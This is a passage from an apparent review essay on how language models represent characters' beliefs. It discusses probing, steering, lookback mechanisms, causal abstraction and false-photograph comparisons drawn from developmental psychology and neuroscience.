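| Towards the character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from the oracle's view | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "character yes, oracle no" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Steering towards the character's belief alone had no more effect than steering in a random direction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the oracle's view dominates the activations so strongly that it overpowers the change. Another possible reason is that this direction doesn't favour either answer. It stands for "Noor believes this", which fits almond milk if she saw the swap and oat milk if she didn't. The combined direction fits only the outdated answer, because that is the only answer Noor can believe while the oracle rejects it.

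The combined direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs but lowered accuracy on true beliefs by ten points, partly because the model gave more answers in an unusable form. When the model had to infer a character's belief from the character's actions, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 22% to 44%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell further, from 91% to 61%.

Zhu and colleagues had found separate directions for each kind of question. When they reused the directions from the original questions on the other kinds, the benefit partly carried over. Accuracy at predicting characters' actions rose from 30% to 40% for characters with false beliefs and fell by two points for those with true beliefs. In backward reasoning, accuracy rose from 22% to 38% on false beliefs and fell from 91% to 73% on true ones. The heads and directions are therefore relevant to more than one kind of question about beliefs.

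### Model size, training and prompts

Bortoletto and colleagues extended the probing to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They probed the residual stream instead of single attention heads. The oracle's label was easy to read from the first layers onwards in nearly every model, while the character's label became readable only in the middle layers.

Probes identified the character's belief more accurately in larger models. The best probe reached about 80% accuracy in Llama-2-13B, but only about 60% in the similarly sized Pythia-12B, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text. Training a model to follow instructions also improved accuracy, by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama but very little in the largest Llama. These patterns suggest models acquire the information gradually as they get better at predicting text.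 They also make it risky to generalise from Mistral-7B to current models, which are far more capable.

The accuracy of the readings of the character's belief depended on the prompt. It improved when the story stated Noor's initial belief. It fell when Bortoletto and colleagues added ten random tokens or a statement from an unrelated story. It also fell when they specified that the question was about the end of the story, which they had expected to help. Readings of the oracle's view stayed around 95% accurate or higher.

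Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models' representations of other people's beliefs are brittle. This is plausible, since a few stray words would not make a person lose track of Noor's belief. But the probe reads only the last token, and added text can change what the model stores there. The model may still represent the belief elsewhere in its activations, or it may compute the belief only when asked about it.

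### Probes that solve the task themselves

A probe might get the right answer by doing the reasoning that researchers want to attribute to the model. A powerful enough classifier could learn to work out what Noor believes from the full text of the story, and its success would then show only that the model had retained the text.

Linear probes are less open to this objection because they can do so little. Suppose that the activation held only two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement says almond milk and −1 if it says oat milk, and the second is 1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she didn't. Noor believes the statement in the cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and disbelieves it in the cases (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ gives these scores:

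| Case | Does Noor believe it? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | w₁ + w₂ |
| (−1, −1) | yes | −w₁ − w₂ |
| (1, −1) | no | w₁ − w₂ |
| (−1, 1) | no | −w₁ + w₂ |

The two "yes" scores average zero, and so do the two "no" scores, so no cutoff can separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, whatever the weights. The probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. It can do better only on an activation in which the model has already combined the statement with what Noor saw.

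The best head in Mistral averaged 78.3%, barely above that limit, but it probably does carry some of the combined information. A probe that got exactly three cases right would be correct on every statement in one version of the story and on only half in the other. This head's probe was 80.7% accurate when the character had seen the change and 76.2% when the character had missed it. Nonlinear probes scored higher, but they are weaker evidence because they could combine the information themselves by multiplying the two numbers.

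Bortoletto and colleagues tried to rule out this problem by retraining the probes on randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. This is a weak test because shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a very powerful probe would fail to predict them for new stories. It would catch mistakes such as testing a probe on the stories it was trained on. Their second control, compressing the activations to far fewer numbers before training, is more helpful because it leaves the probes less room to find accidental patterns. The probes kept most of their accuracy.

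The objection is stronger when the probe is itself a language model. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) had one copy of Llama-3-8B process a negotiation over food, water and firewood. They inserted its activations from a chosen layer into a second copy and asked that copy how much each speaker wanted each item. The second copy identified the first speaker's wants 37% of the time using activations from the earliest layer, 41% from layer 2 and 2% from layer 24. The ordinary model scored 40%. Li and colleagues conclude that models represent mental states mainly in their early layers.

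A simpler explanation is that the earliest activations are still close to the words of the conversation, so the second copy could infer the answer from those words itself. Late layers may give poor results only because the second copy can't interpret activations in that form. Li and colleagues report that simpler probes also did best on early layers, but people who are negotiating often say what they want, and a probe could detect that from individual words.

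Li and colleagues then trained the first copy's early layers on the correct answers until the second copy could read those answers better. They call this steering, but it changes the model's weights, unlike adding a direction while the model runs. The second copy's accuracy from layer 24 rose from 2% to 51%, and human judges' ratings of the dialogue's reasoning about the other person's mind rose from 0.17 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a useful way to improve a negotiator, but it shows only that a model can learn to carry the information to later layers, not that the original model did so.

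### Labels that follow the wording

Even a very simple probe can succeed by tracking wording that correlates with the labels. Zhu and colleagues prevent the simplest version of this by pairing each story with both statements, so the words "does not see" alone don't predict whether Noor believes the statement. But a probe could still succeed with a rule that accepts the milk named first if the story says "does not see" and the milk named last otherwise. A model might contain a direction that tracks this rule and has nothing to do with belief.

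To separate wording from belief, researchers need to change the wording and keep the belief the same. Shuffling the labels can't do this, because it breaks their connection with both. Zhu and colleagues applied the heads and directions from their original stories to ToMi, a set of simpler stories in which, for example, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen moves a belt. Nothing in this story says what Evelyn doesn't see. Mistral's accuracy on the false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0% with these directions, while with random directions it was 63.3%. This counts against the idea that the directions depend on the phrase "does not see".

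Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found a clear case of a probe that had learned the wording of its training prompts. They trained probes to detect what a model infers about its user, such as gender or education, from prompts that stated the information in a stock phrase. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 on real conversations, in which the model has to infer the information from context. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 on them.

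*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studies whether models grasp what a user intends to communicate. As precautions, the researchers matched the surface wording of the examples, tested each probe on a phrasing left out of its training, and compared the probe with a classifier that is given only which words occur, not their order. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents more than which words occur.

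Some confounds concern content instead of wording. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes trained on true and false statements may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The same could happen with Noor, because after a barista pours oat milk, "the pitcher contains oat milk" is a likely thing to read next, regardless of who believes it. Varying the phrasing would not reveal this, but using stories in which the character has an odd false belief would, because the belief would then differ from the likely statement.

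### Changing a belief or changing a preference

The combined direction in Zhu and colleagues' experiment always favours the outdated answer, so its effect may be no more than a bias towards that answer.

Such a bias can even raise the share of stories in which the model gets both versions right. Suppose a model's score for "oat" minus its score for "almond" is −5 when Noor saw the swap and −1 when she didn't. It answers "almond" both times, though by a smaller margin when she missed the swap. Adding 3 to both differences gives −2 and 2, which makes both answers correct. The steering contained no information about Noor. The model already distinguished the two versions, and adding the same amount to both moved only the second difference above zero. Adding 6 instead gives 1 and 5, and the model wrongly answers "oat" even when Noor saw the swap.

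This would explain why accuracy on false beliefs rose as accuracy on true ones fell. The results for DeepSeek-7B, the second model that Zhu and colleagues tested, fit the explanation even better. Steering raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% and lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%, but the share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering in a random direction gave 40%.

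Zhu and colleagues also found that steering left Mistral's scores on general knowledge and grammar unchanged, which shows that it did not damage the model. But those tests don't involve choosing between an outdated answer and a current one. A better check would be to ask the steered model what the coworker, who knows that the pitcher contains almond milk, believes is in it. If the model answers oat milk for the coworker too, the direction favours the outdated answer rather than Noor's point of view.

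Bortoletto and colleagues obtained larger gains without this trade-off. They averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong completions of the same stories, then added the resulting direction to the model's activations as it answered. In Llama-2-13B-chat, accuracy rose from 84% to 97% on true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on false ones. The share of stories in which the model got both right rose from 47% to 91%. That share also rose from 31% to 87% for backward reasoning and from 38% to 54% for predicting actions. A bias towards outdated answers could not have improved accuracy on true beliefs.

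The steering direction might still be a direction for giving correct answers, since the two sets of completions differed in whether they were correct. Bortoletto and colleagues also tested it on stories in which the event doesn't affect the milk, such as one where a musician starts to play, and accuracy improved there too. They take this as a sign that steering does no harm. It also suggests that the direction does something more general than help the model take the perspective of someone who has missed a change.

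Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, dealt with the preference problem more directly. In one example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. Models normally complete "The cup is" with the true colour. At the last token, Steele and colleagues copied in the activation along a few directions from another text, in which someone believes a different object is, say, green. If the copied activation carried a preference for a particular colour, the model should have answered "green". Instead, the copied activation made the model answer with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, whatever that colour was, every time and in all three model families tested.

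Removing those directions during an ordinary run had the opposite effect. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The directions for belief also worked when "believes" was replaced with "reckons" or "is convinced", although Steele and colleagues checked this in only one model. This is much better evidence that a model separates belief from fact and relies on the separation than a higher score on false-belief questions would be. But these sentences state Anna's belief outright, and the model only has to name a colour.

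### What a model believes about its user

In a conversation, the other mind that matters most is usually the user's. Holmov and colleagues had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They used its answers as the labels, so they didn't have to decide what the user was really like. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model, which saw the question but not the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first.

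To change one of the model's beliefs, such as the user's gender, the researchers moved these 128 numbers towards the average for the other answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. The other 12 attributes also changed in 37% of cases on average. Some of these changes might be reasonable, since evidence about someone's education is also evidence about their income, but the method did not cleanly edit a single belief.

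Holmov and colleagues also found that editing what the model inferred about the user's intentions made it more or less likely to refuse the same harmful request. A belief about a person should have this kind of effect, because editing the inference changed a different kind of behaviour. However, the direction for bad intentions may overlap with the direction that controls refusal, which would produce the same result without the model drawing any conclusion from the user's intentions.

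Most of these are beliefs about what kind of person the user is. A case closer to Noor's would be one where the user wrongly thinks two medicines are safe to take together. The model would have to represent the user's mistake separately from what it has learned about the medicines, and use both in its reply.

### Information that a model has but does not use

Steele and colleagues also found that a probe can detect a distinction perfectly even when the activations that control the answer don't encode it. At the word for the colour, a probe distinguished believed colours from real ones with 100% accuracy in nearly every layer. But when they changed the directions at that word that control which colour the model names, answers about reality shifted nearly as much as answers about belief. Those directions encoded the colour, but not whether it was the real one or the one Anna believed in.

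In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) looked for the same gap between beliefs and actions. They used a cooperative game to test four models that process both images and text. In the game, two characters hold levers that keep gates open while a third passes through. Whether a character should release its lever depends on whether it has seen the third character cross. Linear probes could read this from the models' activations with 78% to 94% accuracy.

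Majumdar and colleagues pushed the activations strongly in one direction and then the other, and counted how often the model's answer differed between the two:

| Question | Answers that changed when they steered along the belief direction |
|---|---|
| Did the character see the crossing? | 15–41% |
| Can the character know whether it happened? | 29–40% |
| Should the character release the lever? | 0–6% |

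Removing the direction also left the choice of action unchanged, so weak steering does not explain the earlier result. None of the 12 differently worded prompts got the models to base their actions on what the character had seen. The models nearly always advised holding on to the lever. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models represent the belief but don't pass it on to the part of the computation that chooses an action.

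The models did poorly on the questions about seeing, too. When the crossing happened out of the character's sight, they answered correctly at most 31% of the time, even though a probe could detect that the character had missed it. The models were also fairly small, and they may use information about belief in a nonlinear form that these probes can't detect. But the experiment shows why researchers should also test steering on questions other than the one the probe was trained to answer.

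## How a model works out what a character believes

A probe can detect that a model has information about Noor's belief without showing how the model worked it out. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the whole process, from reading the story to producing the answer. They concluded that the model labels the people and things in a story by order of mention, then uses the labels to look up the information it needs, much as a cloakroom attendant uses numbered tickets.

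### Stories about who poured what

In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt begins with instructions, which include that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that the answer is "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container. Some versions add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his:

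| Question | Nothing said about who sees whom | Bob can see Carla, but she can't see him |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's belief about the bottle | beer | beer |
| Bob's belief about the cup | unknown | coffee |
| Carla's belief about the bottle | unknown | unknown |
| Carla's belief about the cup | coffee | coffee |

Prakash and colleagues built a dataset of such stories, CausalToM, because they needed to change one detail at a time while keeping the rest of the story coherent. This is impossible in many existing stories. For example, if opening a gate releases a flood, the rest of the story makes no sense when the gate is changed to stay shut. CausalToM combines 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

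Of the 15 models tested, only Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B answered more than 80% of questions correctly both with and without the sentences about who sees whom. The experiments use only stories whose questions the model answered correctly, so the results are about how it reaches correct answers.

Each character in these stories either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. No character has a false belief, because nobody changes a container's contents once it is full.

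### Pointers, addresses and payloads

These labels, called ordering IDs, are parts of the activation that mark whether a character, container or drink is the first or second of its type in the story, regardless of the word used. Here, Bob, the bottle and beer are each first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.

In what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, the model makes two copies of a label. It stores one copy, called the address, at an earlier word, along with information it may need later, called the payload. It places the other copy, called the pointer, at a later word. An attention head at the later word matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the payload. In a cloakroom, the payload would be the coat, the address would be the number pinned to it, and the pointer would be the owner's ticket.

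The matching uses ordinary attention. A head multiplies the vector at the later word t by one table of weights to get a query, q_t, and the vector at each earlier word s by another to get a key, k_s. The attention that t pays to s is then

weight on s ∝ e^(q_t·k_s / √d)

where d is the length of the query. A pointer and an address that are copies of the same label produce a large product q_t·k_s, so the head attends mostly to the matching word.

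Suppose the label for "first" is (1, 0) and the label for "second" is (0, 1). The address at "beer" combines the labels of Bob and the bottle, which gives (1, 0, 1, 0), and the address at "coffee" is (0, 1, 0, 1). A question about Carla and the cup produces the pointer (0, 1, 0, 1). The pointer's dot product with the address at "coffee" is 2, and its dot product with the address at "beer" is 0. If the head's weights scale these to exponents of 6 and 0, "coffee" receives e⁶, or about 400, times as much attention as "beer".

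A question about Bob and the cup produces the pointer (1, 0, 0, 1). Its product with each address is 1, so it doesn't favour either drink. The right answer is "unknown", but the pseudocode that Prakash and colleagues give for these stories has no step that outputs it. Their account therefore does more to explain how the model finds a belief than how it recognises that a character has none.

Storing information this way is useful because a transformer computes its activations for the story without access to the question, which comes later. It can't single out the one fact that will matter, but if it labels everything, it can retrieve any fact once the question arrives.

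### Two lookups in a row

To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model performs two lookbacks at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer":

1. In the binding lookback, the pointer consists of the labels for Carla and the cup, which the model has copied from the question. They match the address at "coffee". The payload is the drink's own label, "second drink".
2. In the answer lookback, "second drink" becomes the pointer. It matches a copy of the same label at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word "coffee" itself.

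There is therefore a short stage when the model has selected which drink is the answer but has not yet retrieved its name. This makes the account testable, because changing the label at that stage should have a different effect from changing the name later.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

Prakash and colleagues tested their account with a method called causal abstraction. Researchers write down a candidate algorithm and propose which activations in the network correspond to each of its variables. They then take a pair of stories and replace a variable's value in the first story with its value from the second. They do this in the algorithm, and do the same in the network by activation patching. If the network works like the algorithm, both should give the same new answer. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs in which they do:

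accuracy = (pairs with the same answer after the swap) / (all pairs)

In the most telling test, the first story is the one about Bob and Carla, and the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink. The second story has other drinks, and its correct answer is "tea", the first drink. The experimenters copied the activation at the last token from the second story into the first. The result should depend on what that activation holds at the layer in question:

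| What the copied activation holds | Answer the algorithm gives | Layers of Llama-3-70B where the model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The pointer, "first drink" | beer | 34–52 |
| The payload, "tea" | tea | after 56 |

The model agreed with the algorithm almost every time across 80 pairs of stories. The answer "beer" is important because it is wrong for both questions. If the activation had held the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea", and if the patch had merely disrupted the model, it would not have answered "beer" so reliably. The activation must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then applied to the story it was given. Swapping only a 20-dimensional part of the 8,192-dimensional activation was enough to change the pointer, and 33 dimensions were enough for the payload.

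Because the story had only two drinks, the activation might instead have encoded "the other drink". Prakash and colleagues later used stories with three each of characters, containers and drinks, where "the other drink" would not be enough to identify one, and found the same pattern of results in Qwen2.5-14B.

The experimenters tested the binding lookback by reversing the two sentences of the story, so that "beer" became the second drink. They then copied the activation at each drink's name from the reversed story into the original, which changed the words' labels but not the words themselves. The label for Carla and the cup was now at "beer", so the algorithm's answer to the question about Carla's cup was "beer". The model also gave this answer when they copied the activations at layers 33 to 38.

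Another test changed the labels at their source, in the names of the characters and containers. If the model copies each label to both the address and the pointer, this should change both copies, and they should still match. As expected, the model kept its original answer. When the experimenters held the activations at the drinks' names fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model switched to the other drink. This switch occurred for layers 20 to 34 and is hard to explain unless the model compares two copies of the same label.

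### When one character can see the other

If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model must include the coffee in Bob's beliefs. Prakash and colleagues propose that it does this with a third lookback. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who sees whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the question and the words after it as a pointer. The payload then lets the model use what Carla did to work out what Bob believes.

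To test this, they took stories in which a character could not see the other and copied in activations from versions in which the character could. If the patch works, the answer changes from "unknown" to the drink. Whether it worked depended on which words and layers they patched:

| Words patched | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who sees whom | 10–23 |
| The question and answer | after 31 |
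| Both | after 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, patching the sentence or the question alone had no effect, but patching both did. This makes sense if an address at one has to match a pointer at the other, because changing only one of them breaks the match. If the model had simply moved the information from the sentence to the question, patching the question should have started to work as soon as patching the sentence stopped working.

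It is less clear what this lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it is the ordering ID of the character being watched, here Carla. Their patches worked less well when they stopped the second sentence about visibility from drawing on earlier sentences, which suggests that this sentence collects something important from the earlier ones. But in a story with two characters, "Carla" and "the other person" are the same character, so the experiment can't show which of the two the model represents. Stories with three characters could distinguish them, but none of the three models consistently answered those correctly once the story said who could see whom. The visibility lookback is therefore the least certain part of the account, although it is the part that most resembles taking someone's perspective.

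### Other models and other stories

Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern of results on 80 pairs of stories each, so the procedure is not unique to one model. Prakash and colleagues did not search for the small subspaces in these two models because of the computation required.

They also tried Llama-3-70B on BigToM, a more varied set of stories that includes false beliefs. In one test, the answer to the original story was "almond milk", the second of its two possible states. The answer to the other story was "thrilling plot", the first of its two. Copying the pointer from the other story made the model answer "oat milk", the first state in the original story. This worked in layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as in CausalToM. Patches to the sentence about what a character saw had similar effects.

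Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they could not run all of their tests on BigToM. They also found that the directions that carry the pointer differ considerably between the two sets of stories. The model seems to follow a similar procedure in both, but an experimenter could not use the directions from a story about Bob to find the pointer in a BigToM story.

Order of mention also becomes less useful in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. They copied in an activation from a second list in which Ann loves pie, Ann comes second, and the question is about her. The model's new answer then depends on what the activation refers to:

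| What the activation refers to | New answer |
|---|---|
| The second position in the list | jam |
| Ann | ale |
| Pie | pie |

In lists of 20 groups, position controlled a small Gemma model's answers about groups at the beginning and end of the list, but explained only about 20% of its answers about groups in the middle, where the model relied more on the other two kinds of reference. The same mixture appeared in all nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, and an algorithm that combined the three kinds predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. Ordering IDs are therefore probably a good description of how models handle two people in a restaurant, but an incomplete description of how they handle the characters in a novel.

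### How much causal abstraction can establish

Some researchers doubt that agreement between a network and an algorithm means much. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that experimenters often can't read an algorithm's variables directly from the activations, so they use a map to convert the activations into another form, swap part of the result and convert it back. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network perfectly matches almost any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network gives the right outputs and that different inputs always produce different activations.

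In their experiments, even networks that could not do the task matched an algorithm for it. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy, so the match must have come from the map. This is the same problem as a probe solving the task itself, except that it arises here in an experiment that intervenes on the model.

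Simple maps are less prone to this. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, roughly as the model learned the task. The complicated maps also failed when the test sentences used names not in the map's training data. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, since some networks store information in non-linear ways.

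Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof and defend the method. Geiger also co-wrote the lookback paper. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since the map lets an experimenter control the network. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child compares two pairs of pictures by judging whether the pictures in each pair are the same, we can expect the child to manage pairs of arrows as well as pairs of faces. A map fitted to particular inputs gives no basis for predicting how the network will handle new ones.

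The lookback experiments are fairly safe from the objection that a powerful map could solve the task for the model. Most of them swapped whole activations and used no such map. The searches for smaller subspaces used a linear method, and the researchers checked the results on 80 pairs they had not used to fit it.

A stronger doubt is that several algorithms can match the same network, as Maxime Méloux and others show in work cited by Sutter and colleagues. The "beer" result rules out algorithms that carry only the word "tea" forward, but not a rival in which the same labels have different meanings. In particular, swapping labels cannot establish whether the link between Bob, the bottle and beer represents what Bob believes or what he did.

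### A belief or a record of events

When the story does not mention who sees whom, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob pour into the bottle?" The model could answer by looking up who poured what, without representing a belief. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, the model only has to add her actions to its record of Bob's. This filtered record, which leaves out whatever a character neither did nor saw, resembles the minimal theory of mind that Apperly and Butterfill attribute to apes and infants. The prompt also states the rule for filtering, so the experiments don't show that the model would apply it without being told to.

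To tell a filtered record from a belief, researchers would need stories in which Bob is misinformed, for example because Carla tells him that the cup contains tea. CausalToM has no such stories. It also doesn't show how a model chooses between an outdated belief and the present facts. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) later identified a signal that influences this choice.

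Some evidence suggests that models put beliefs from different sources into a common form. Steele and colleagues used stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. They also used direct statements of belief, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue". In models without instruction training, the directions that controlled the answer for one kind of belief were 74% to 97% as effective for the other. In an instruction-trained Qwen model, the directions for stated beliefs were only 47% as effective for beliefs based on seeing.

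We would expect this if the model had a single belief state that several kinds of evidence can produce, as Whiten proposed for animals. But the directions at the colour word also control answers about the cup's real colour, so the two kinds of belief may share only a way of storing colours at that word. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of this amounts to belief.

Geiger and colleagues hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. The pointers in the lookback experiments clearly meet the first two conditions, at least as representations of which drink the question is about. To test the third, researchers could study the stories that Prakash and colleagues set aside because the model's answers were wrong. Suppose the model's answer is that Carla believes the bottle contains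 beer, although she couldn't see Bob fill it. If the activations at the visibility sentence wrongly indicate that she could, and correcting them also corrects the answer, the model has misrepresented what Carla saw.

That would still concern what Carla saw, so researchers should also ask the model what she will do. When a customer orders a beer, Carla should reach for the bottle if she saw Bob fill it, but she may have to ask him if she didn't. If the model also uses the visibility ID to predict behaviour, swapping the ID should change its prediction of her action as well as its answer about her belief. CausalToM asks only about beliefs, so nobody yet knows whether this happens.

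## Whether the mechanism is specific to minds

A model that labels characters and containers by order of mention could use the same labels to answer questions about a warehouse that don't involve anyone's beliefs. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced may therefore be domain-general. To test whether a mechanism is specific to minds, researchers need a task that closely resembles a false-belief task but involves no mind. A psychologist devised such a task for children in the 1980s, using a camera.

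### The false-photograph task

Zaitchik-Samet (1989), in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, wanted to know why three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks. Several psychologists thought that young children misunderstand how minds acquire beliefs. If so, the same children should do better with photographs, which they can see and hold. She showed them puppet plays in two matching forms:

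| | False belief | False photograph |
|---|---|---|
| A record forms | Walter leaves his marbles on the bed | Bert photographs a rubber duck on the bed |
| The world changes | his mother puts them in the toybox | Ernie puts the duck back in the bathtub |
| Question | Where does Walter think his marbles are? | In the picture, where is the duck? |
| Correct answer | on the bed | on the bed |

The children could not see the front of the photograph when they answered. Questions about photographs were no easier than questions about beliefs. In a second experiment, four-year-olds answered 94% of the belief questions correctly and 72% of the photograph questions, although they had just said correctly where the object was when the puppet took the picture. Zaitchik-Samet concluded that young children have trouble with representations in general.

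The two tasks could be equally hard for children and still require different abilities. *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion* (Perner, Leekam and colleagues, 1998) also found that the tasks were equally hard on average, but children who did well on one did not reliably do well on the other. Drawing children's attention to the back of the photograph improved their answers, which suggests that some had been unsure whether the question was about the picture or the real scene.

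Josef Perner also objects that the photograph isn't false. It correctly shows where the duck was, while Walter is wrong about where his marbles are now. A child could therefore answer the photograph question just by remembering where the duck was. But the same shortcut works for the usual false-belief story, because Walter thinks his marbles are where they used to be.

### Whether the brain has machinery for beliefs

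Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, used the photograph task to look for brain regions specialised for thinking about minds. Adults in a scanner read short stories. In one, Emily believes John when he says his Ford is a Porsche. In a matching story, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down while the film is developing.

Saxe and Kanwisher found that a region at the temporoparietal junction, on both sides of the brain, responded more to stories about beliefs than to stories about photographs. In seven people, they located the region with one set of stories and measured its response with another. Its signal rose by 1.6% for false beliefs and 0.7% for photographs. The belief stories do not seem to have been harder, because participants answered questions about them slightly faster.

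The region also responded more to stories about what people want, such as parents hoping to hold a birthday party outdoors, than to descriptions of people's appearance, which produced no more activity than descriptions of objects. A want doesn't have to be an outdated record, so a region that only detected outdated records should not respond this way.

*False belief vs. false photographs* (Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta, 2011) raises an objection based on the difference in speed. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls when people have to hold more in working memory. If photograph stories are harder, they may suppress the region, and belief stories would then produce more activity even if the region did nothing special for beliefs. In the experiment, 15 people read photograph stories more slowly than belief stories and answered questions about them more slowly and less accurately.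 Questions about what the photograph showed were the hardest, and they were the only ones that people with better working memory answered more accurately (r = 0.53, p = 0.04).

The objection affects much research, since *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* covers 15 imaging studies that compare belief stories with photograph stories. But Callejas and colleagues did not scan anyone, so they did not test their possible explanation of the brain results. Memory load also explains the other comparison less well. Remembering that Emily is tall seems no harder than working out what kind of party Susie's parents want, yet descriptions like Emily's produced the weaker response.

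The region may also have other functions. In *Activity in right temporo-parietal junction is not selective for theory-of-mind* (2008), Mitchell points out that a similar area responds when people redirect their attention in tasks that don't involve other people. The following year, however, Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues reported separate areas for attention and theory of mind in *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction*.

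Brain injuries show what people can do without a particular brain region. In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007) gave 11 patients two silent video tasks in which they had to find a hidden object. In the belief task, a woman looks into two boxes and leaves. A man swaps the boxes, and she returns and marks the wrong one. In the photograph task, she photographs the open boxes before he swaps them. Patients who had a specific difficulty with the belief task also failed the photograph task, and those who passed one passed the other. Three of the patients had damage to the left temporoparietal junction.

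This suggests that people use some of the same mechanisms to reason about beliefs and photographs, although one injury can damage two neighbouring mechanisms. The scans are fairly good evidence that part of the brain responds especially to mental states, but weaker evidence that people need a special mechanism to work out what someone falsely believes.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues reported a version of the photograph test for language models that included a third kind of record, taken from the programming language Python. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B and repeated some measurements in Gemma-2-27B.

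| | The record is out of date | The record is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move it |
| Photograph | someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it | someone photographs it afterwards |
| Python | b = a.copy(), then a[1] = 'S' | b = a, then a[1] = 'S' |

The answer to the Python question is the value of b[1]. Calling a.copy() makes a separate list, which keeps its old contents when the program changes a. Writing b = a only gives the same list a second name, so the change also appears in b.

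Sahin and colleagues patched one attention head at a time at the last token of the prompt. Normally, changing whether Alice's belief is out of date also changes the correct answer, so a head could affect the result just by carrying the word "Elm". They avoided this by reversing the truck's journey in one of the stories:

| | Story the patch comes from | Story that receives the patch |
|---|---|---|
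| The truck moves | from Elm to Juniper | from Juniper to Elm |
| Alice sees it move | no | yes |
| Correct answer | Elm | Elm |

If the patched head carries a street name, the model should still answer "Elm". If it carries something like "her information is out of date", the model should look for the old location in the story it is reading and answer "Juniper", which is wrong for both stories. The researchers scored each head by how far the patch moved the model towards that answer:

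score = (L_Juniper − L_Elm after the patch) − (L_Juniper − L_Elm before it)

where L is the logit for each street. Other pairs of stories changed the correct answer while Alice's belief stayed out of date, or stayed up to date, in both. A third set changed both things at once.

The heads that carried the out-of-date signal were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of Qwen's 48 layers. Those that affected which word the model retrieved were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated (r = 0.21). Their sum almost perfectly predicted the scores for pairs that changed both whether the record was out of date and which word was retrieved (r = 0.98), and the same was true in Gemma (r = 0.99). Qwen therefore seems to use some heads to detect whether a record is out of date and later heads to retrieve the answer.

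Sahin and colleagues then compared the scores across the three kinds of record:

| Records compared | Correlation for the out-of-date signal | Correlation for fetching the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

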